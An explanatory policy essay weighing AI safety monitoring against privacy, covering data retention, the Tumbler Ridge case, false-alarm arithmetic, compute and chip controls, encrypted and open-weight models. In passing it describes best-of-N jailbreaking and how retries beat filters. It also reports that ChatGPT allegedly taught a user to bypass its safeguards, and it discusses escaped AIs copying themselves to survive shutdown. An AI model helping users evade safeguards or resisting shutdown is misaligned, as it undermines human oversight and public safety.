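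Some attacks can't be detected from any single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. If the system doesn't keep earlier messages, each version looks like an isolated attempt. The provider has to store messages for a while to see the pattern, and this is where safety monitoring conflicts most directly with data minimization.

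### How long the companies keep conversations

ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that the company will erase a deleted chat within 30 days, unless it needs to keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already separated it from the user's account. The company may also keep "temporary" chats for up to 30 days for safety. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini app were looser. The app kept chats for 18 months unless the user chose another period, and for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them.

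Businesses could get stricter terms through a zero data retention contract, under which the provider stores neither the prompts nor the answers once it has processed them. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this by default for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Fable and Mythos models up to version 5.2, which was released in November. It requires at least 30 days' retention for all of them, including when a customer uses them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Some eligible businesses have a temporary exemption.

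Anthropic says that its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, and that it records every access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. But its description of the exceptions has become vaguer. The original version, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, allowed staff to look only if a conversation was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. It also promised tools that prevent reviewers from copying or exporting anything. The current version gives flagged content as one example of when staff can review conversations, and no longer mentions the block on copying.

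Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to hurt its business if competitors didn't follow, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI didn't follow, and in August it announced that eligible customers could keep zero retention on its most advanced models, except for images that may show child sexual abuse.

Anthropic then changed its approach. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the public beta of a system that lets business customers keep the 30 days of records in their own cloud storage. Metz explains that Anthropic's software scans the records there and alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't read the conversation that triggered the alert. OpenAI is testing a similar arrangement.

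Competition made monitoring more private within six months, but only for businesses. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits more than 100 of them, including large banks. People who pay for Claude at home get no such arrangement, and Anthropic already kept their conversations before June. The arrangement also weakens safety when the customer is the one misusing the model, because only the customer can read the evidence and it has a reason to hide it.

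Stored chats can serve purposes other than safety. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns business customers that little now separates safety monitoring from "potential government visibility".

The companies check identities mainly for the versions of their models that are best at hacking. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all limit these versions to vetted people or organisations. Individuals applying to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme, must be adults, prove their identity and protect their accounts with hardware security keys, according to OpenAI's help pages. In April 2026 OpenAI said that its less restricted cyber models might come with extra limits for customers on zero retention, because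 it sees less of what they do (VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*).

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, after its staff concluded that she was using it in "furtherance of violent activities", but had not told the police.

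CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered referring the account to police but decided that the messages did not show an imminent and credible risk. The company said it tries not to refer too many people because unannounced police visits can distress the account holder and referrals raise privacy concerns. About a dozen employees had debated the case, and some wanted to warn the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*.

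Collecting more data would not have changed that decision. The software had flagged the account and people had investigated it. They disagreed about how much evidence justifies calling the police.

Her second account is a better argument for more surveillance. She opened it despite the ban, and OpenAI found it only after police published her name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. Checking every user's identity might have stopped her from opening it, but then nobody could ask a chatbot about an illness or a violent partner without giving their name.

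OpenAI promised Canada's AI minister that it would get better at catching banned users who return, and set up a direct contact for Canadian police. By April, its published criteria allowed a referral even if the user hadn't mentioned a target, a weapon and a date. The risk still has to be imminent and credible, but staff have more discretion to infer it.

Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that an American journalist later obtained some of the conversations and found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. If so, part of the failure lay in the model, and OpenAI could look for the same fault by testing the model, without watching more people.

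The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating OpenAI, over ChatGPT's answers rather than any excessive monitoring of users. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the office wants to know how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers, and whether those answers could influence behaviour. The office first asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to hand over documents in September. OpenAI has challenged the order in court. A privacy regulator is therefore trying to find out from a developer how its model behaved before people died, as many AI safety campaigners want someone to do.

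Several victims and families are suing OpenAI, and the provincial government is considering legal action. This pressure may lead AI companies to report more people. A company that risks a lawsuit if it stays silent, and rarely hears from people it reported needlessly, will probably call the police too often.

### Ten thousand false alarms for each real case

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how rare real plotters are. In a made-up example, a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and one in ten million of them, or 120 people, is planning mass harm. The provider's software catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

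Even an error rate of 0.1% across 1.2 billion people means the software flags 1.2 million innocent people, about 10,000 for each real plotter. If the provider sent every flagged name to the police and they visited everyone, 99.99% of the people visited would have done nothing wrong.

A second stage of review helps a great deal. Suppose human reviewers correctly flag 90% of the plotters they see and wrongly flag 1% of the innocent people. A second team with the same accuracy then checks the flagged cases without being told what the first team decided.

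| Stage | Plotters remaining | Innocent people remaining | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 10 million |
| After the software | 119 | 1.2 million | about 10,000 |
| After the first review | 107 | 12,000 | about 112 |
| After the second review | 96 | 120 | about 1 |

After two reviews, the list is short enough for police to investigate properly, but 24 of the 120 plotters have escaped detection. The reviews themselves also intrude on privacy, because strangers have now read the conversations of 1.2 million innocent people. At five minutes per person, the first review alone takes 100,000 hours, or a week's work for 2,500 people.

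The last row is optimistic. The innocent people the first team fails to clear, such as novelists and security researchers, are those whose messages look most like a real plan, so the second team may well misjudge them too. The 99% is also optimistic, because a careful plotter can lie about the purpose of a question or use another company's model.

A provider can reduce the harm from false alarms by matching its response to how sure it is. If Fable 5 wrongly passes a chemistry student's question to a weaker model, the student gets a worse answer, but wrongly sending armed police to the student's door could be dangerous. So a filter that affects almost 5% of sessions can be tolerable, even though a much more accurate filter would not be tolerable for choosing whom to arrest.

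The provider can also watch fewer people. If only 10,000 vetted users can access the most dangerous version of a model, the software in the example would wrongly flag about ten of them. Those users give up more privacy than ordinary customers, but they applied for access and know the terms. For anyone worried about both surveillance and catastrophe, this looks better than searching everyone's chats, provided the versions available to the general public lack the dangerous abilities.

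### Checking who rents the computers

Governments can apply know-your-customer rules to computing power. These rules make a seller verify who a customer is before providing a sensitive service. Banks have followed such rules for decades, and the United States now applies a version to data centres that rent out AI chips.

American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but the companies could apparently still rent time on them legally in countries such as Malaysia, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers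 companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit corresponds to roughly 760 of them, far more than the single chip a student might rent for a weekend.

Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them, to show that they didn't know of any forbidden use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that can't or won't answer questions about these checks is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before selling. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that suppliers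 also have to consider who ultimately benefits from the computing, since a restricted company could rent through an intermediary.

These questions are mostly about companies. A data centre can find out who owns a customer without reading what the customer computes. An earlier American proposal, from January 2024, would have intruded much further. It would have made American cloud companies collect the names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses of all their foreign customers, however little they rented, including dissidents abroad who used an American server to host a website.

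Early commentary on the November rule comes mostly from law firms and concerns compliance and legal authority more than civil liberties. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers. Civil liberties groups can comment until 19 January 2027. They have more reason to worry about what the rule could become than about its present form, because once data centres have a system for checking customers, a government could lower the limit or ask for the names of individuals.

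The rule reduces catastrophic risk only slightly. Its purpose is to keep computing power from China, so an American company can train a dangerous model without triggering it. Customer checks might slow an AI that had escaped control and was trying to rent computers, but such an AI could run copies of itself on far fewer than 760 chips.

### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Large-scale AI training requires a building full of chips, so it is fairly easy to monitor. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what a society should do if mass destruction requires almost no resources. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it.

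His main example is an imagined world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, a few would want to do it, out of hatred, madness or a wish to blackmail, and the threat of punishment wouldn't stop all of them. Cities could not survive long. The 120 plotters in the invented example would be enough to destroy such a world, though they would be only a minor threat to one where each could kill just a few people.

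The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world with limited policing, no effective global government, and people with a wide range of motives. He doesn't claim to have proved the hypothesis, but thinks nobody should be confident it is false.

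For a world in which any individual could destroy a city, Bostrom considers policing that can stop almost anyone before they act. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can call in a response team. Bostrom describes this system to show what such policing would involve, and presents it as an option to weigh, with serious dangers of its own.

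"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" contains the strongest argument that surveillance could prevent a catastrophe. If a weapon capable of mass destruction becomes cheap enough, someone in a large population will probably use it, so the argument doesn't depend on the watchers being especially wise or the public especially bad. AI could supply such a weapon, for example by guiding an untrained person through the design of a pathogen. But the argument justifies surveillance only if such a weapon exists, and a government that already wanted more surveillance would have a strong reason to claim that one does.

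### What the cameras would add to the danger

A system that can stop any plot can also stop any protest, and Bostrom himself warns that building one creates the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" even if its builders never intend to abuse it. The "Voter Data Agreement" that a DOGE staff member signed illustrates the risk on a small scale. A ruler who had the tags could find political opponents before they held their first meeting. If that ruler could never be removed, people would permanently lose control of their future, which would itself be a catastrophe.

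False alarms would also far outnumber real plots. A detector with the 0.1% error rate from the invented example, applied to eight billion people, would flag eight million innocent ones. They would find it hard to clear themselves, because the system is meant to intervene before anyone has done anything. Bostrom's officers would filter out many of the mistakes, as the reviewers do in the example, but they would have to watch those people's lives to do so.

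The third objection is the risk of losing control of AI. No human workforce could watch eight billion video feeds, so an AI would have to do it. That AI would have everyone's private data and sensor feeds, and could send armed teams to any address. People would have deliberately built something close to a complete integrating AI. If its aims went wrong, or someone stole control of it, few people could resist. Splitting the records among separate stores would reduce this danger, but also make the system worse at connecting the purchases, messages and movements that reveal a plot.

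Someone who accepts the hypothesis can reply that a risk of tyranny is still better than certain destruction, which is hard to dispute if those are the only choices. Usually there are narrower options. Making a pathogen takes materials and equipment as well as instructions, so companies that sell synthetic DNA can check their orders. AI providers can limit the most dangerous abilities to vetted users and monitor those users closely. Bostrom also considers restricting dangerous technologies, although he doubts that anyone could halt technological progress in general.

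These narrower checks work only while people have to go through a seller or provider to get a dangerous ability. Someone who runs a powerful model on their own computer has no provider to refuse them, log their use or call the police.

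## Do encrypted and locally run AI models make catastrophe more likely?

Someone who doesn't want an AI company to read their chats can use an encrypted service, where even the operator can't read them, or run a model on their own computer. Either way, no provider can notice if that person is planning an attack. But the company behind an encrypted service can still switch it off, which nobody can do to a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

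### How a company can answer questions it can't read

End-to-end encryption works for messages because the company only has to deliver them. A chatbot has to read a question to answer it, and the most capable models are too large to run on a phone. Confidential computing gets around this by running the model in a sealed part of a server's processor that the server's operator can't read. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that this separates whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it. For example, a cloud company can own the server while the chip's maker provides the security.

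WhatsApp's version is called Private Processing. Suppose a user asks it to summarise 80 unread messages from a family chat. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes roughly these steps:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a real WhatsApp app but not whose.
2. The phone connects through another company's relay, which removes the user's internet address before Meta receives anything.
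3. Meta's system picks a server without knowing who the user is. The server's processor signs a report containing a digital fingerprint of the software in the sealed area.
4. The phone checks this fingerprint against a log kept by a third company, currently Cloudflare. If the fingerprint isn't there, the phone sends no messages.
5. The phone encrypts the 80 messages with a temporary key that only it and the sealed area hold. The model writes the summary and returns it encrypted, and the sealed area keeps no access to the messages afterwards.

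In data protection, purpose limitation normally depends on an organisation keeping its word, but in the fourth step the phone can check which software will handle the data before sending any.

Meta announced Incognito Chat, a private chatbot built on this system, on 13 May 2026. Meta still said in August that it was rolling out over the coming months, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*. Another planned feature, Side Chat, would let people consult the AI inside an existing WhatsApp conversation (*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, 2026).

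Apple has run a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that in June Apple extended the system beyond its own data centres for the first time. The new servers handle the most demanding tasks, including those of AI agents, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

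Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, runs a smaller service called Confer. He says only users can read their chats, according to Constantin's *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (2026). He thinks the big AI companies could build private services too.

### What the operator can still see

Some information leaves WhatsApp's sealed area. Meta receives approved log entries and figures such as processor load, and for some features it may see the user's IP address. If a question needs current information, the model writes up to five search queries of at most 100 characters each and sends them to Meta in readable form. Meta passes them to a search engine without the user's identity. Meta might therefore see that somebody searched for a dangerous chemical, but it isn't supposed to be able to tell who. Users can turn web search off.

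Sealed areas can also fail to keep data private. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before launch and found several flaws that broke its privacy protections, all of which Meta has fixed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that sealed areas "aren't a silver bullet", because attackers can exploit any input the system fails to check. Meta's own paper acknowledges that researchers have sometimes bypassed such protections, and Meta doesn't try to defend against an attacker who colludes with the chip makers.

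Some privacy advocates therefore don't trust these services much. dkg's *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which accompanies an ACLU article, says confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful as Meta, and recommends running the AI locally. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the EFF by Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), also finds AI that runs entirely on the user's device less concerning.

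These weaknesses harm privacy without making anyone safer, because a company that promises it can't see users' data won't routinely check it for misuse, even if a determined employee could access it.

### What a filter in the sealed area can do

A safety filter can run inside the sealed area, next to the model. Meta told reporters that Incognito Chat would refuse problematic questions or steer the conversation elsewhere, according to ARY News' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp*. But Meta designed Private Processing so that the company can't learn what any such filter decides, even indirectly from the amount of data passing through it. As a result, the filter can't alert a human reviewer when it blocks an answer.

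This matters most for people who keep trying. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter. Someone who tries 300 rewordings has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An ordinary provider that bans the account after three blocked attempts cuts that chance to about 3%, unless the person opens another account.

An encrypted service that keeps nothing between sessions can't connect attempts in different sessions, but it can limit how many there are. Meta's anonymous credentials each work only a fixed number of times, partly so that Meta can restrict how heavily anyone uses the system. With a limit of 20 requests, the chance of success in the example would be 18%. A limit that low would annoy ordinary users, but a higher one would stop fewer attackers.

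A sealed service also leaves less evidence. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI could look up what ChatGPT had told the killer, and a privacy regulator could demand documents. Incognito Chat doesn't save conversations. WhatsApp users can keep a record of what they send to Private Processing, but the record is off by default, and someone planning a murder has little reason to turn it on. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, thinks questions to an AI should stay private but worries about a lack of accountability for its answers, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*.

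Marlinspike wants AI companies to monitor their models instead of their users. Constantin reports that he calls the present way of policing misuse "a machinery of mass surveillance" larger than any before it. He proposes that companies train narrow models that each detect one kind of bad behaviour and use them to check the general models. This could help find a model whose aims have gone wrong. It would work less well against misuse, because a model that answers a saboteur's innocent-looking question about electrical relays may have no bad tendencies to detect.

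Encrypted services also have safety advantages. They don't store a month of every user's conversations that an escaped AI could steal. Confidential computing might also make the models harder to steal. Anthropic distinguishes a model's owner from the data's owner, and the same kind of sealed hardware can protect both from whoever runs the server.

The company also keeps control of the software. Apple's devices trust only the Private Cloud Compute software that Apple has approved, and Meta can revoke a faulty version of its own software. If a model were dangerous, either company could withdraw it from everyone without reading any chats. But they would be slower to discover the danger. If an agent in Apple's sealed area began ignoring its users, Apple would probably have to learn of it from complaints or its own tests.

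### Why nobody can recall a published model

To run a model at home, a person needs its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights. The electricity company could run its complaints agent on such a model in its own building. Customers' complaints would then never reach an AI provider, and no provider could change the model or raise the price.

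But if the agent began opening the engineers' files, only the company's own staff could notice, and a small company might not have anyone checking. Running the model locally also wouldn't limit what the agent could read, and a thief could still steal the data, as with the original Recall.

A developer might discover a month after releasing a model that it can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The developer could delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same, but copies people had already downloaded would still work. Those copies can run without an internet connection, so the developer can't see how they are used. Users can also retrain them to stop refusing requests, so the developer's safety training offers limited protection against someone determined to remove it.

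| | Ordinary chatbot | Encrypted service | Open-weight model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the chats | User and provider | User | User |
| Can users remove the filter? | Not easily | Not easily | Yes |
| Who might notice repeated attempts | Provider | Nobody, across sessions | Nobody |
| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column describes a model that fits on a personal computer. The largest open-weight models need much more hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which could monitor their use as any other provider does. A well-funded group could avoid this monitoring by buying its own hardware.

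### The dispute over California's SB 1047

This disagreement became public in 2024 over a Californian bill, SB 1047, which proposed duties for developers of the most powerful models and for the companies that rent out computers to train them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists Encode, then called Encode Justice, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety among the bill's co-sponsors.

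Supporters of open models feared that developers of these models could not comply with California's SB 1047. A developer can control a model on its own servers, but it can't guarantee the safety of every retrained copy on other people's computers. A coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) called the bill's restrictions a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier, and argued that safety researchers need open models to study how AI works. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to consider the serious harm the bill might do to open-source software. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

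The EFF had different worries. In its letter of 26 March 2024, it took the position "support if amended", saying that it couldn't support the bill as written and wanted it to concentrate on creating a public computing cluster (EFF, 2024). It objected on privacy grounds that companies renting out computing clusters would have to collect customers' personal information, keep records for seven years and give them to the state on request. It also feared that a required shutdown mechanism could give the government control over models that people were using lawfully. The letter did not argue specifically for open weights, but two years later Matthew Guariglia told Congress that the EFF opposed limits on which models a company may release.

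The EFF's letter also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that a phishing email may be an ordinary email with a malicious link, so a model can't refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write emails at all. If they are right, a filter in a sealed area will miss this kind of misuse, because it checks only the text. A provider that could see the account's other activity might catch it, but that requires the surveillance the EFF opposes. Email services could also block the malicious link without knowing who wrote the message or which model they used.

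### Should developers withhold the most dangerous models?

The case for withholding weights is that publication can't be undone, whereas a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still publish it next year, once defences have improved. Publication would also defeat the checks that AI companies now apply to people who want their best hacking models, since vetting 10,000 customers achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model.

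This argument applies only to models with dangerous abilities. A model that summarises complaints but can't find flaws in control software could be published without much risk of catastrophe. Developers would have to test each model, including versions retrained to remove its refusals, before publication.

Keeping a model closed may also give others only limited time to prepare. If open models match its abilities nine months later, those nine months may be enough to fix many of the software flaws it can find, but are unlikely to be enough to protect a whole population against a new pathogen. A single developer anywhere in the world could end the delay by publishing an equally capable model.

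In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the federal government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to watch for risks. House Science Committee Democrats cited that advice in a letter, which allowed that dangerous abilities might justify SB 1047's precautions but said the evidence so far suggested otherwise. In the two years since, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal, and the leading companies have begun restricting their models' hacking abilities. These events don't show that today's open models are too dangerous to publish, but they weaken any argument that relies on the 2024 evidence.

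Another argument for open models is that they allow many separate AIs instead of a single one that integrates everyone's data. If a thousand companies each run a complaints agent on their own servers, no single provider holds all their data or can shut them all down. A ruler who wanted to watch everyone would have to gain access to a thousand systems. Someone who distrusts governments and large AI companies more than criminals has good reason to prefer open models.

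However, if all thousand agents run the same open-weight model, a flaw that makes one of them obey hidden instructions probably affects the rest. The provider of a hosted model can fix such a flaw for everyone at once, but companies running local copies each have to install the fix, and some never will.

Published weights also make it easier for an AI to survive a shutdown, which is one form of loss of control. A hosted AI would first have to copy itself out of its developer's computers, and the evidence that current models can replicate on their own is conflicting. An open-weight model is already available outside those computers, and although it would still need hardware and a person or program to start it, no developer could stop every copy.

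Encrypted and local models protect users and make it harder for one company to hold everyone's data, but they also let more misuse go unseen. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for everyday assistants, because a model that can't help much with an attack doesn't need close monitoring. For a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen, an encrypted service is risky, and publishing the weights is worse because the operator of an encrypted service could at least withdraw the model after the first warning.

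## Is the control of AI chips a repeat of the encryption wars?

Nobody can recall a published AI model, but running it still takes chips, and training a new frontier model takes many thousands of them. A government that knows where those chips are, or can stop them from working, has some control over dangerous AI without reading anyone's chats. In August 2025 Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, compared such controls to the Clipper chip, an American government project of the 1990s that would have given the police access to encrypted phone calls. Privacy campaigners helped to defeat the Clipper chip and still count that among their greatest victories. If the comparison is right, they should also oppose these chip controls, which some people who fear an AI catastrophe are lobbying for.

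### How the Clipper chip worked

The Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip in April 1993. It would go into telephones and encrypt calls by a secret method that the National Security Agency had designed. Each chip would have its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. An officer with legal authority to tap a phone could get both halves and combine them to decrypt its calls.

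The two phones set up a new key for each call. Before anyone spoke, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the call key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police who were listening could read the serial number, use it to fetch the two halves of the chip's key, decrypt the call key and hear the conversation. To stop people from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless it got a block that looked genuine.

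In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how to fake the block. The receiving chip tested it with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed. This took less than an hour on average. The phones would then encrypt the call as usual, but the police would find nothing useful in the block. The flaw did not let criminals listen to calls, although a thief who stole both halves of the keys could have done so.

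The EFF, the ACLU and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility campaigned against the chip, and tens of thousands of people signed a petition. Technology companies opposed it too, because they doubted foreign customers would buy equipment to which the American government had the keys. By 1996 the project had ended, and the government had bought most of the phones.

### Did commerce or liberty win?

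People still disagree about why the Clipper chip failed. Civil liberties groups tend to credit the public's refusal to let the government listen in. Others credit companies that wanted to sell encrypted products abroad and had more influence in Washington than the petitioners.

The two explanations are hard to separate in this case. Nobody had to buy a Clipper phone, so customers could end the project by refusing, and the campaign and Blaze's discovery gave them reasons to refuse. But the government's limits on exporting strong encryption lasted until about 2000, well after the Clipper chip had failed. By then, online shops and banks could not do business without encryption. The delay suggests that arguments about liberty alone were not enough to win the wider dispute.

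Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, argues in her 2024 keynote *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* that the victory was also narrower than campaigners remember, because it left commercial surveillance untouched. An encrypted connection keeps thieves from reading a shopper's card number on its way to an online shop, but the shop can still record everything the shopper looks at and sell the record. During the 1990s, the Clinton administration mostly let companies regulate themselves on online privacy.

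Her argument implies that "no backdoors" is an incomplete privacy policy. It would keep the government out of AI chips but would not limit what a chipmaker or cloud company learns about its customers.

### From location reports to remote shut-off

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or its firmware, the basic software that operates it, that reports on or restricts the chip's use. The proposals range from mild to drastic:

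- Location reports show roughly where a chip is.
- Usage reports also show something about its work, such as how many hours it ran at full power or how many other chips it worked with.
- A limit on linking lets a chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of others. A few hundred linked chips could run a finished model for customers, but they would take far too long to train a frontier one.
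- An operating licence is a digital permit that expires. The chip stops working unless the issuer renews it.
- Remote shut-off lets someone outside the data centre stop the chip at any time.

Location and usage reports provide information about a chip, while licences, shut-offs and limits on linking chips together take some control away from its owner. Only measures that take control away could directly stop an escaped AI. If such an AI were running on 500 rented chips, the chips could report their location accurately without interrupting it.

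Nvidia's comparison with the Clipper chip was aimed at remote shut-offs, but the American law now closest to passing concerns location.

### How a chip can prove where it is

The usual proposal is delay-based location verification, which uses a signal's travel time to estimate distance. It depends on "landmark" servers in known locations, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Modern AI chips can already prove their identity with a secret key that each chip holds.

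Suppose a company says its chip is in Kuala Lumpur. A landmark server in Singapore, about 300 km away, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Because the number is random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.

If the signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the number, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel at about two thirds of that speed, so the chip is probably within 1,000 km. Shenzhen, a Chinese city with a market in smuggled chips, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 26 through fibre, so the chip can't be in Shenzhen.

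A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up. Delay makes the chip seem farther away, which doesn't help someone trying to make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia. But the test gives only a maximum distance. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. An honest company with poor equipment might therefore fail, and someone would have to visit it or ask questions.

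Estimates of the accuracy differ. The former engineer Tim Fist expects the method to identify the country, according to TechSpot. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, is more optimistic and puts the error at about 50 miles (80 km) in *The Chip Security Act*. Through fibre, each millisecond between question and reply adds 100 km to the possible distance, so an 80 km limit requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds. That would require a landmark server near every data centre and hardly any delay in the equipment between them. Country-level accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from most of China, but it works less well near a border, as in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from China.

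The secret key is a more serious weakness. If a smuggler extracts it, a cheap computer in Malaysia can sign replies for a chip in China. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes an early draft of the American law for not explaining how to verify location if someone breaks into the protected part of the chip, or what to do about users who fake the signals. The method also can't test a chip that has no network connection. Even a correct location doesn't show who is renting the chip, which is the problem the American cloud customer checks of November 2026 address.

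### The Chip Security Act

Smugglers get around the American ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China. Erich Grunewald, who studies the control of computing power, told Transformer that a shell company typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Some shipments contain a handful of chips and others 10,000.

The size of the smuggling trade is disputed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the known diversion was tiny compared with the computing power China already had.

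The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to show that their chips have not been diverted. A bipartisan group of eight members introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a version in the Senate the same month. An AI plan published by the White House that July also called for officials to explore location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government itself would spend about $12 million administering the bill up to 2031.

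The full House did not vote on the bill separately. Its supporters instead tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Act and two other bills on chip exports, but the Trump administration had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

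On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed to enter the final package, according to unnamed sources cited by Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg. The sources said the bills had changed very little. But Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December, when some lawmakers were still trying to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. The Chip Security Act was therefore likely to become law but had not yet done so.

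*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the bill's main House sponsor offered in June, contains the most detailed recent wording. Within a year of passage, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. A company could comply by using timed signals. It could instead accept regular inspections, or have a trusted American firm that runs the data centre certify that no chips are missing, so a data centre without an internet connection could also comply. The Secretary could drop the requirements if they harmed American competitiveness too much.

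The amendment exempts chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for data centres. It doesn't require the Secretary to order a kill switch, a "geofence" that stops a chip from working outside an approved area, or any location check that needs new hardware.

### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that controls built into a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia says the Clipper chip created central weak points that an enemy could exploit and made people distrust the products that contained it.

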